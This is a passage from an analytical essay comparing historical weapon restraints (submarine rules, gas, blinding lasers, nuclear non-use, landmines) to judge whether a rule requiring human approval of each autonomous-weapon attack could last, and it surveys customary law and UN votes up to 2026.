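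In a speech that Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes, Kranzbühler said that the Americans had acted lawfully and that both cases depended on the "scope and interpretation" of the submarine agreement. He was presenting what looked like a plain breach as a dispute over how the agreement applied.

The judges accepted part of this and refused to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They ruled that he had broken the rules by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the danger zones, because the states that wrote the 1936 text knew about such zones and made no exception for them. The US Navy lawyer Harbin recounts in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* that they also found his orders against rescue to be a violation. But they did not count his breaches of submarine law when they sentenced him to ten years, partly because of Nimitz's answers. In Harbin's view, this decision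 made the offence unpunishable.

The Mallisons think the judges should not have convicted him on this point. They argue that nearly every neutral ship in the danger zones was working for the Allies, and that all the main navies had read "merchant vessel" to exclude ships that took part in the war effort. The drafters' note supports them on ships that sail in convoy or have orders to fire on submarines. It gives much less support to their broader reading, because "at the moment participating" does not naturally describe a ship carrying rice. Holwitt considers the American campaign plainly illegal. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written permission for it, which suggests that the navy had doubts too.

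Courts were stricter about killing people after their ship had sunk. The German captain Heinz Eck spent about five hours attacking the survivors and wreckage of the Greek steamer Peleus with machine guns and grenades. A British military court sentenced him and two of his officers to death, though the prosecution did not charge them with sinking the ship without warning. The Allies did not apply the same standard to themselves. After the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943, American aircraft and patrol boats killed Japanese survivors in the water, and the Mallisons note that nobody investigated.

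The 1936 rules are still formally in force. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law that experts published in 1994, repeats them but allows navies to attack merchant ships that carry troops, sail in convoy or have weapons that could damage a warship. The US Navy's handbook goes further. According to Harbin, it also makes an exception when the enemy has made merchant shipping part of its war effort and obeying the rules would endanger the submarine or prevent its mission. That exception would have covered most of the Pacific campaign. Protection for survivors, by contrast, has become stronger on paper. A 1949 Geneva Convention requires both sides to search for the shipwrecked, including merchant sailors, after each engagement.

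### Which principles went, and which only changed their reach

All three rules put a side that obeyed alone at a disadvantage, but they ended differently. Rulers ignored the crossbow ban, the first balloon ban expired, and the submarine rule is still law although Germany and the United States both abandoned it in the Second World War. In 1950, someone judging the submarine rule by its legal status would have called it settled, even though what navies had done suggested it was dead.

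In these cases, navies kept saying that civilians deserved protection but stopped counting merchant sailors as civilians. After the war an American officer, William Barnes, argued that merchant ships, "armed or unarmed", were effectively warships. New facts justified part of this change, since a ship that rams submarines or radios their position is taking part in the fighting. They did not justify sinking fishing boats, as Cutter could see at the time.

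The governments that rejected the 1907 ban on bombing from the air still accepted the principle that civilians should not be attacked, but disputed how to apply it. By 1942 Britain was overriding that principle by aiming at civilians. States later restated it in a treaty, as we would expect if they had never really stopped believing in it, but the treaty came too late to protect the people of Hamburg.

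Crozier tied the balloon ban to a date because he expected aircraft to become accurate, but when the date came, nobody had to show that they had. If the ban had instead lasted until bombers could hit their targets, it would still have been in force in 1941. A government that objects to autonomous weapons only because their software makes too many mistakes could write the acceptable error rate into its rule requiring human approval, and specify who measures it.

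The American case shows that leaders' speeches can be a poor guide to whether C will last. For two decades American leaders condemned unrestricted submarine warfare, while the navy's war plans came to depend on it. The pressure to abandon C may vary more with circumstances, however, than the pressure to abandon the submarine rule did. A submarine gave up its main protection every time it surfaced to search a ship, whereas a drone that waits for approval loses little unless its radio link doesn't work, in which case it may lose everything.

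## Earlier weapon rules that held, and the landmine ban under strain

European armies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, though both sides had large stocks of it. In the same war, navies abandoned the submarine rule and air forces burned cities. The rule against gas has survived several serious violations since then. States have also kept a ban on blinding lasers, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the closest precedent for a rule requiring human control, because a mine explodes without anyone deciding to set it off. Five countries left that ban in 2025 and 2026.

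### Gas

The first treaty on gas failed within sixteen years. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. A cylinder isn't a projectile, so German officials could claim they had not broken the treaty. Both sides soon fired gas shells too, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

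The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by prohibiting the use of poisonous gas in war, however it was delivered. States could still make and store gas. Many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so for them the protocol in effect banned only first use.

Italy broke this promise in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In Europe, Britain made plans in 1940 to gas any German troops who landed on its beaches, and Germany secretly produced nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Yet apart from a few disputed incidents on the Eastern Front, no army used gas on a European battlefield. The restraint applied only to combat, since the German authorities were murdering Jews and other prisoners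 in gas chambers throughout these years.

Fear of retaliation explains much of this. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing German cities. He thought it absurd to consider morality, and pointed out that bombing open cities had once been forbidden too. He compared the change to fashion moving between long and short skirts. The chiefs replied that gas would not help to win the war and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill dropped the idea, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

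Fear of retaliation explains less well why the United States didn't use gas against Japan. By early 1945 Japan had little ability to strike back with gas, and American planners considered using it on Iwo Jima, where about 20,000 Japanese soldiers were dug into tunnels. But President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island without it.

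In his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness explains the special horror people feel at it. High explosives also kill horribly, and a soldier wounded by gas in the First World War was less likely to die than one hit by a shell. Price traced the taboo to historical accidents instead. Governments had banned gas shells before anyone had a useful one, so gas entered warfare already marked as illegitimate. In the 1920s people feared gas attacks on cities, partly because the chemical industry and its military allies had exaggerated the danger to win support. Governments also came to see restraint as a duty civilised states owed each other, which helps explain why Italy felt freer to use gas in Ethiopia than it would have in France.

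If Price is right, the rule against gas became socially robust without anyone first establishing that gas is morally worse than explosives. In that case C, the rule that a person approves each attack, could also last even if its foundations are disputed, though it would need some luck as well as good arguments.

The gas rule is also easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple limit, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. C is harder to define, because it depends on what counts as one attack.

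### What Legro found

Clarity can't be the whole explanation, because the submarine rule was clear about what a captain had to do before sinking a ship. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compared the rules on submarines, bombing and gas in a 1997 article called "Which Norms Matter?". He rated each rule as it stood before the Second World War by how precisely it defined the forbidden conduct, how long it had lasted and survived challenges, and how widely governments accepted it. On these measures the submarine rule was at least as strong as the gas rule, and the bombing rule was the weakest. If the ratings had predicted behavior, navies would have obeyed the submarine rule at least as long as armies refrained from using gas.

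Legro found a better explanation in the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarines as a means of destroying trade, so it soon pressed to escape the rule. The British navy saw them mainly as support for its battleships and had less interest in breaking the rule. Britain's air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while Germany's concentrated more on supporting the army. Most army officers disliked gas because it slowed their own troops, depended on the weather and did not fit the kind of war they had trained for, so few pressed to use it even when they might have gained from it.

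War is a hard test of whether service culture explains a country's decisions, because a country fighting for survival has strong reasons to ignore its officers' habits. Legro's *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996) calls decisions on the use of force "least likely" cases for that reason. If service culture affects those decisions, it probably affects others too.

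Still, culture and norms are hard to separate. Officers may have neglected gas partly because their governments had condemned it, and a service that has neglected a weapon for twenty years will naturally consider it unhelpful. If so, Price's and Legro's accounts could describe different stages of the same process. Legro's test also covers only one war. His explanation does not by itself account for Italy and Japan, whose armies used gas when the other side had none.

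For C, his findings suggest looking at what armies train people to do and which weapons they buy. Whatever its government says in Geneva, a drone force will find reasons to keep operators if it builds its tactics around them, and to drop human approval if it builds its tactics around uncontrolled swarms.

### Gas after 1945

The taboo against chemical weapons survived the 1980s, though an observer in 1988 could reasonably have concluded that it was dying. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran during the decade, and in March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing perhaps 5,000 people. The UN Security Council had condemned Iraq's use of gas in 1986 but imposed no penalty, and the United States kept helping Iraq in the war. But in 1993 governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids states even to possess such weapons and created an inspectorate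 to check. Almost every state has joined, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

In August 2013, Syria killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. The American count was more than 1,400. Syria's government denied responsibility, then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some capability and used gas again. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, other sites in 2018. In 2021, the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denied it.

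Syria's and Russia's denials suggest that governments still expect to be punished for admitting that they used gas. The penalties have varied much more than the denials, depending on the culprit and its allies. Inspectors could also sample soil and victims' blood, which is how they established what had happened in several Syrian towns.

### Lasers that nobody much wanted

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It is one of the few bans adopted before armies had deployed the weapon widely. The US Army was already developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was marketing one, the ZM-87, with a range of two kilometres or more. The Red Cross had been convening experts since 1989 to discuss the weapons' effects, and the Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, changed its position shortly before the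 vote. More than a hundred states have since joined the protocol, and nobody has documented blinding lasers in regular use on a battlefield.

The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not laser technology itself. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable sensors or dazzle people temporarily, even if one of these lasers accidentally blinds somebody. They therefore gave up very little, especially since a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Generals also did not want thousands of their own troops coming home blind.

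The campaign against autonomous weapons often cites this case because it shows that states can ban a weapon before they depend on it. However, an army that gives up blinding lasers loses an unpleasant weapon whose job it can do by other means, whereas an army that keeps C may be unable to attack at all when the enemy jams its radio links. Some automatic defences that fire without individual approval have also been in service for decades, so it is too late for an early ban on those weapons.

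### Nuclear weapons

No nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though none has accepted a treaty that bans their use in all circumstances. The usual explanation is deterrence, in which each side refrains because the other would retaliate. This explains the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union well, but the United States also refrained in wars against several enemies that could not have retaliated.

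Nina Tannenwald examined those wars, including Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 war against Iraq, in an influential 1999 article and a later book on what she calls the nuclear taboo. In 1953, when the United States had around ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they must somehow remove the taboo on using them. His complaint suggests that the taboo affected the government's choices. By 1991 American leaders barely considered nuclear use, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the United States feared a chemical attack. Tannenwald concludes that restraint began partly as prudence and became a matter of identity, so that officials came to see nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do.

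Deterrence can explain more than she allows in some of these cases. China and the Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam, and American officials wanted to keep weapons in reserve for a war in Europe. There were also practical objections. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good against troops scattered in the jungle, and that American bases would be excellent targets if the enemy obtained such weapons. T. V. Paul, in his 2009 book on nuclear non-use, prefers to call non-use a tradition. He thinks leaders mainly feared for their country's reputation and did not want to set a precedent that others might follow, concerns they could have had without feeling horror at the weapon itself.

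Countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them, as Egypt and Syria did to Israel in 1973 and Argentina did to Britain in 1982. They presumably did not expect a nuclear reply. That expectation is consistent with a taboo, but they could also have reasoned that a nuclear strike would be a foolish response to a limited war. Iraq seems to me Tannenwald's best evidence, because by then nuclear retaliation was not a concern. Even there, conventional bombs were working, which could also explain why nuclear weapons were not used.

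The taboo is a different rule from D, which requires a person to decide on any nuclear launch. A president who personally ordered a nuclear strike would comply with D but break the taboo. The nuclear case also shows that a restraint can last for eighty years without researchers being able to tell whether morality or fear maintains it. Morality and fear would lead to different choices only if someone had a great deal to gain from using a nuclear weapon and nothing to fear.

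### Mines at sea: one hour

A mine explodes when something touches it or comes near, and nobody decides at that moment to attack that person or vessel. It is debatable whether the mine "selects" its target, since it only responds to a trigger, but no human is in or on the loop. Norwegian People's Aid's *Anti-Personnel Landmines and Anti-Vehicle Mines* states that once a mine is activated, "there is no human control of the application of force".

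Governments first regulated such weapons at sea. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and drifted. China, which had been neutral, told the Hague conference of 1907 that they had killed more than 500 of its people. The delegates responded by adopting the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Article 1 bans laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines may stay live for longer but must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

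A destroyer fleeing a stronger enemy might drop drifting mines in its wake. The pursuers will run into them soon or not at all. After an hour the remaining mines have no military value, but they could still sink a fishing boat the following week. The one-hour limit therefore keeps most of the advantage and removes most of the danger to everyone else. The limit applies B, the rule that people set and limit the targets, place and time of an attack, as does Wood's anti-tank weapon, which switches off after an hour.

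The rest of the convention had large loopholes. It forbade mining enemy ports with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, which allowed it if there was any other purpose as well. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard had to convert them as soon as possible, but there was no deadline. The convention also applied only if every country in a war had joined it, so one outsider released all the others. According to a later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that react to a ship's noise or magnetic field. The convention was nearly useless as a contract between enemies, but the study concludes that it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

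### Mines on land: who sets them off

The 1997 Ottawa Convention prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, which Article 2 defines as those "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A charge that a soldier detonates when he sees the enemy is not an anti-personnel mine under the treaty, because his decision sets it off rather than the victim's presence or contact.

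The landmine ban can allow or forbid the same weapon, depending on how it is set off. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2003) explains that treaty members may fire a Claymore, a small plastic case that sprays steel balls in one direction, by command but may not attach a tripwire. Twenty members were keeping Claymores or similar devices at the time, and eleven of them had declared that they had made tripwire use impossible or destroyed the parts needed for it. Most members had not said whether they had any. Outsiders will find it even harder to check a drone if only a software setting determines whether it needs human approval or acts autonomously, because a setting can't be destroyed in front of witnesses.

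The treaty's members did not adopt a general principle that no device may kill without a human decision, so the treaty is not an early version of C. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal under it, and they kill truck drivers and tank crews without anyone approving the attack. The reasons in the preamble are about civilian harm. Mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians, and keeping refugees from their homes years after wars had ended. These objections would carry much less weight against a mine that could recognise civilians and switched itself off when the fighting stopped.

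The ban worked well for twenty years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2023* (2023) reported that only two members had ever broken the ban on use, Yemen in 2011–12 and Ukraine in 2022. Non-members mostly complied too, and *Landmine Monitor 2021* (2021) recorded new use by government forces in only one country, Myanmar. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Annual deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from around 25,000 in the late 1990s to a few thousand, but rose to at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020.

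### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. They said in the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) that the region's security had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined, that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's government announced a similar decision in April.

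A withdrawal from the landmine ban takes effect six months after a state gives formal notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland left on 10 January 2026, and Poland's exit was due on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined. They had been members for about 13 to 23 years, judging by the ratification dates in *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026).

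Under Article 20 of the treaty, a state that is at war when its six-month withdrawal notice ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to prevent governments from dropping the ban as soon as it became inconvenient. But the rule also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as these five states did.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of its parliament's security committee, said Ukraine could not stay bound by these rules when its enemy had no restrictions at all, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine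 has since made and used mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones.

The other members responded more firmly to Ukraine's suspension of its obligations than to the withdrawals. At their December 2025 meeting, described in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback, and some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this response too mild. On Ukraine, the members affirmed that the treaty does not allow a member to suspend its obligations.

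None of the departing governments argued that killing civilians with mines is acceptable. The four ministers said they would remain committed to humanitarian law, and the Finnish army says it would map any minefields it laid and plan how to clear them. They disputed whether a country facing Russia should accept this particular ban. In the terms used for changes to C, the governments are overriding the rule, because they cite military need and don't claim to have discovered that mines are harmless. We might therefore expect them to return when the threat recedes, but Polish and Finnish plans suggest a longer stay outside the treaty. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed since 1999, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

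The ban has not collapsed, however. It had 166 members before the withdrawals and now has 162, after five left and Lebanon joined. Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own, when giving up mines could put it at a disadvantage.

### The American argument for mines that expire

The United States never joined the treaty, mainly because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, and its own rules have changed with its presidents. President Obama limited anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. President Trump cancelled that limit in January 2020, and the White House said the limit could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored it in June 2022. But in November 2024 he agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said this was because Russia had begun leading its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles (The Moscow Times,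 2024).

The latest policy is in a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden rules, removed all geographic limits and allowed regional commanders to authorise mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". He described mines as a "force multiplier" that helps outnumbered troops slow an enemy and steer it to where other weapons can hit it. He also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. Interim rules apply until he signs one.

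The interim rules still forbid mines that stay live indefinitely. Every mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it if that fails. The memo argues that such mines "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". The 1907 rule relied on the same reasoning but set a limit of one hour. Unlike the Baltic governments, the memo claims that the weapon has changed. If the mechanisms are reliable, this is partly right, because a mine that has destroyed itself cannot kill a farmer months later. During those 30 days, though, it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child any better than the mines of 1997 could. The memo also encourages the armed forces to acquire devices that someone can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off afterwards, which would restore some human control.

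### The cases side by side

The table also includes the three rules that did not hold, on crossbows, aerial bombing and submarines. "Usefulness" means what an army or navy stood to gain by breaking the rule.

| Rule | Usefulness | Substitutes | Clarity of the line | Reciprocity | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows and bows, 1139 | High, above all in sieges | Few | Clear | Rivals kept theirs | Weapons already common | Ignored |
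| Bombs from the air, 1899 and 1907 | Low at first, high by 1940 | Artillery, at short range | Clear | Several powers refused in 1907 | Before useful aircraft | Lapsed |
| Drifting sea mines, 1907 | Moderate | Anchored mines | Very clear | One outsider released everyone | After harm to neutrals | Never strictly applied, but influenced custom |
| Gas, 1925 | Moderate, less against troops with masks | High explosives | Very clear | Strong in Europe, absent in Ethiopia and China | After mass use | Mostly held, total ban in 1993 |
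| Submarine attacks without warning, 1930 and 1936 | Very high | Surface ships, much weaker | Clear steps, but "merchant ship" undefined | Broke down within weeks | After mass use | Abandoned, still law |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1945 | Vast against cities, doubtful against scattered troops | Conventional bombs | Very clear | Strong between nuclear powers only | After two uses | No use in war since |
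| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Rifles, dazzling lasers | Clear, though intent is hard to prove | Hardly tested | Before wide deployment | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, higher against attacks on foot | Command-fired charges, anti-vehicle mines | Very clear | Russia, China and the US stayed out | After decades of use | Held widely, five exits in 2025–26 |

Whether a weapon rule holds seems to depend most on whether armies have a substitute for what it forbids. They had other ways of doing what gas and blinding lasers did, but a submarine could hardly do its job if it obeyed the rule for submarines. The same applies to mines, because the governments that left the treaty think nothing else would stop infantry as cheaply along a long border. Clarity helps less than one might expect, since the crossbow ban was clear and still failed. Banning a weapon early doesn't guarantee that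 the rule will last either, as the balloon declaration shows.

Under jamming, C resembles the submarine rule, but armies have a partial substitute in drones that finish an attack their operator approved before the link failed. If these drones are good enough for most purposes, armies can keep C without too great a military disadvantage. If targets move too quickly for them, armies will face the same pressure as the submarine captains. C also has a less distinct line than any of the rules that held, and a violation is harder to see than a gas attack or a minefield.

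We should not put much weight on this comparison, because it has only eight cases and five possible causes. Even if each cause were either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The causes also overlap. Gas had a clear line, good substitutes and an enemy able to retaliate, so the table can't show whether the rule would have held with only two of them. Some entries also depend on the outcome. Gas may look only moderately useful because armies that considered it shameful never put much effort into using it well.

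These cases were also chosen because they are famous, and people remember dramatic successes and failures. Since 1980 a treaty has banned weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but it gets almost no attention because hardly anyone wanted such weapons. Including more rules like this would make weapon bans look much more durable, but would be little help in judging a rule that requires an army to give up something useful. The results also depend on when the cases are assessed. In 2021 the landmine ban would have counted as a success, with only one government on record as still laying mines.

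## What law and state votes show

A treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it. The landmine treaty, for example, never bound Russia, which did not join, and it stopped binding Poland when Poland withdrew. No treaty yet requires human control over weapons, so the requirement can be law only if states have made it so by custom.

### Practice that states accept as law

Customary law can bind a state that has signed no treaty on the matter. The statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". This sets two tests. States must generally follow the practice, and they must do so because they believe the law requires it. An army whose operators approve each attack only because its recognition software is poor meets the first test but not the second.

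In a 1969 case about dividing the North Sea seabed, the Court said the practice should be "extensive and virtually uniform" and should include the states whose interests are specially affected. Countries that build autonomous weapons would claim to be specially affected, but so could a country whose people expect to be attacked with them. The practice need not be perfect. In Nicaragua v. United States, the Court held in 1986 that a state tends to confirm a rule when it breaks the rule and then defends itself by claiming an exception. Researchers who study norms also treat such excuses as support for the rule.

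One state can't prevent a custom from developing, but it can usually exempt itself by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is forming. If many important states object, there is no general practice, so no custom forms.

A few rules are peremptory, meaning that treaties cannot override them and states cannot exempt themselves by objecting. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission listed some, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture and the basic rules of humanitarian law. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians is presumably one of those basic rules. So a principle underlying C, the rule that a person approves each attack, may have the strongest legal status, even though C itself has none.

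### The nuclear opinion of 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Governments that thought it did not could cite as evidence that nobody had used such a weapon since 1945, and that since 1961 the Assembly had passed a series of resolutions declaring their use illegal.

Some of the governments on the other side replied that they had held back only because circumstances that might justify a nuclear strike had never arisen, not because they felt legally bound. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court found states "profoundly divided" about what fifty years of non-use meant, so it could not find a general belief in a legal duty not to use nuclear weapons. The resolutions did not establish that belief either, because too many states had opposed them or abstained.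 The first had passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The judges held, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

This did not outlaw nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any use would have to comply with humanitarian law. They then split seven to seven, and on its president's casting vote the Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it could not say whether it would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the judges who voted against this conclusion thought it too lenient.

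The dispute over autonomous weapons resembles the one over nuclear weapons, since all sides accept that humanitarian law applies but disagree about whether there should also be a specific rule. Far fewer states vote against resolutions on autonomous weapons than voted against the nuclear resolution in 1961. But the nuclear resolutions declared the weapons illegal, whereas the recent ones mostly ask governments to keep talking or to negotiate. A government that asks for a new rule may well believe that the rule does not exist yet. Even a few opposing states can matter a great deal if they make the weapons.

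### Can public conscience ban a weapon?

Some lawyers think the law can forbid a weapon even if no treaty or custom prohibits it. They rely on the Martens Clause, which the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed for the preamble of a treaty at the Hague conference of 1899. It broke a deadlock between the great powers and smaller countries, including Belgium, over the rights of civilians who fight an occupying army. Under the clause, in cases the treaty does not cover, people remain protected by principles drawn from custom, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience ("the dictates of the public conscience" in the 1907 version). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, repeats the clause in its own preamble.

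Human Rights Watch argued in a 2018 report that autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause. In its view, they would violate the principles of humanity because machines have no compassion, and the dictates of public conscience because scientists, religious leaders, governments and the public oppose them. Campaigners also cite opinion polls as evidence of that opposition.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that the Martens clause only fills gaps in the law. He saw no gap for autonomous weapons, because the existing rules on protecting civilians cover every weapon, including new ones. In the nuclear weapons case, Britain argued that the clause bans nothing by itself and that Britain's opponents had to find a customary rule. Russia, whose own delegate had proposed the clause, thought later treaties had made it redundant.

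The Court rejected the Russian view, writing that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted". It used the clause to confirm that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons, but did not derive a ban from it. No international court has banned a weapon based on the clause alone.

Under the campaigners' reading, judges could bind a state to a rule it had rejected if they believed the public wanted that rule. Few governments would accept this. Yet if the clause only repeated customary law, there would have been no reason to mention conscience. The clause seems most useful for interpreting existing rules. For example, the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A court might cite humanity and conscience in ruling that, in a crowded street, those precautions include having a person check the target. Such a ruling would require human approval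 in some places, but it would not make C a general rule.

### What states have voted for

Governments adopted eleven guiding principles in Geneva in 2019, the oldest text they have in common. The principles keep humans responsible but allow "human-machine interaction" to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, depending on the circumstances. A government could therefore accept all eleven and still deploy a drone that picks its own targets.

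The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, and then in plenary. Its resolutions are not binding.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
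| Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Not reported | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 resolution did little more than express concern and ask the Secretary-General for a report. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the October 2026 text as a call for negotiations on rules. Support has stayed high while the requests have become more demanding. The important change is that the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the next two.

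The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). In September 2026, only 76 states supported starting negotiations immediately on the basis of an existing text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of the 76 were parties to the 1980 Convention, a narrow majority of its 128 members.

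Governments can also refuse to endorse a text that asks very little of them. In February 2026, delegations from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third international summit on responsible military AI. The summit's twenty non-binding principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, which amounts to A, the rule that a human remains responsible for every use of force. Only 35 countries signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the documents of each of the previous two summits.

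The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries stay free. Some attendees also blamed tense relations between Washington and Europe. Since American officials insist on human responsibility everywhere else, their refusal in Spain is weak evidence that they reject A.

### What the September text requires

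The experts' group in Geneva spent three years on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument and adopted it by consensus early on 5 September 2026. The text is the most detailed statement on human control that the military powers have accepted together, though it is not binding.

It includes a working characterisation of an autonomous weapon, which states had long failed to agree on. In the UN's published transcript of the last day, the chairman explains that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Much like the Pentagon's definition, the characterisation excludes weapons whose users have chosen a particular group of targets, but covers weapons that are given only a class of targets and decide which objects belong to it.

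The chairman and several delegations describe the agreed standard for the human role as "control and human judgment", which is necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict. The word order matters because the American delegation had refused the term "human control" in March. The day before the text was adopted, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. The agreed phrase attaches it only to "judgment", but each side can still describe the outcome in the words it prefers, and Human Rights Watch afterwards reported that the text requires "human control and judgment".

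The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week, shows how loosely delegations read the standard. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise the control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye had already stated that the text does not require constant direct control and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On this reading, the text supports a weak form of B, the rule that humans set and limit the targets, place and time of an attack. An earlier draft contained an assurance that only a human could change a system's targets and mission parameters, and France listed limits on systems changing their own parameters among the things still missing.

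The provision that came closest to accepting C was deleted from the draft. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which reports on a Washington Post investigation, it would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. American and Russian diplomats had it removed during nearly fifteen hours of revisions on the final day. They also removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, and B means little without it. The reference to ethical considerations was also deleted, which makes it harder to claim that these states accept public conscience as a legal standard.

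So a government could launch the drone that loses its radio link and finds a truck by itself, and still comply with everything it agreed to in September, as long as someone had set the mission and would answer for it. Türkiye also declared that it did not accept the text as a statement of "settled rules of customary international law". A lawyer who later cited the September consensus as proof of a customary rule would have to explain why Türkiye's declaration did not undermine it.

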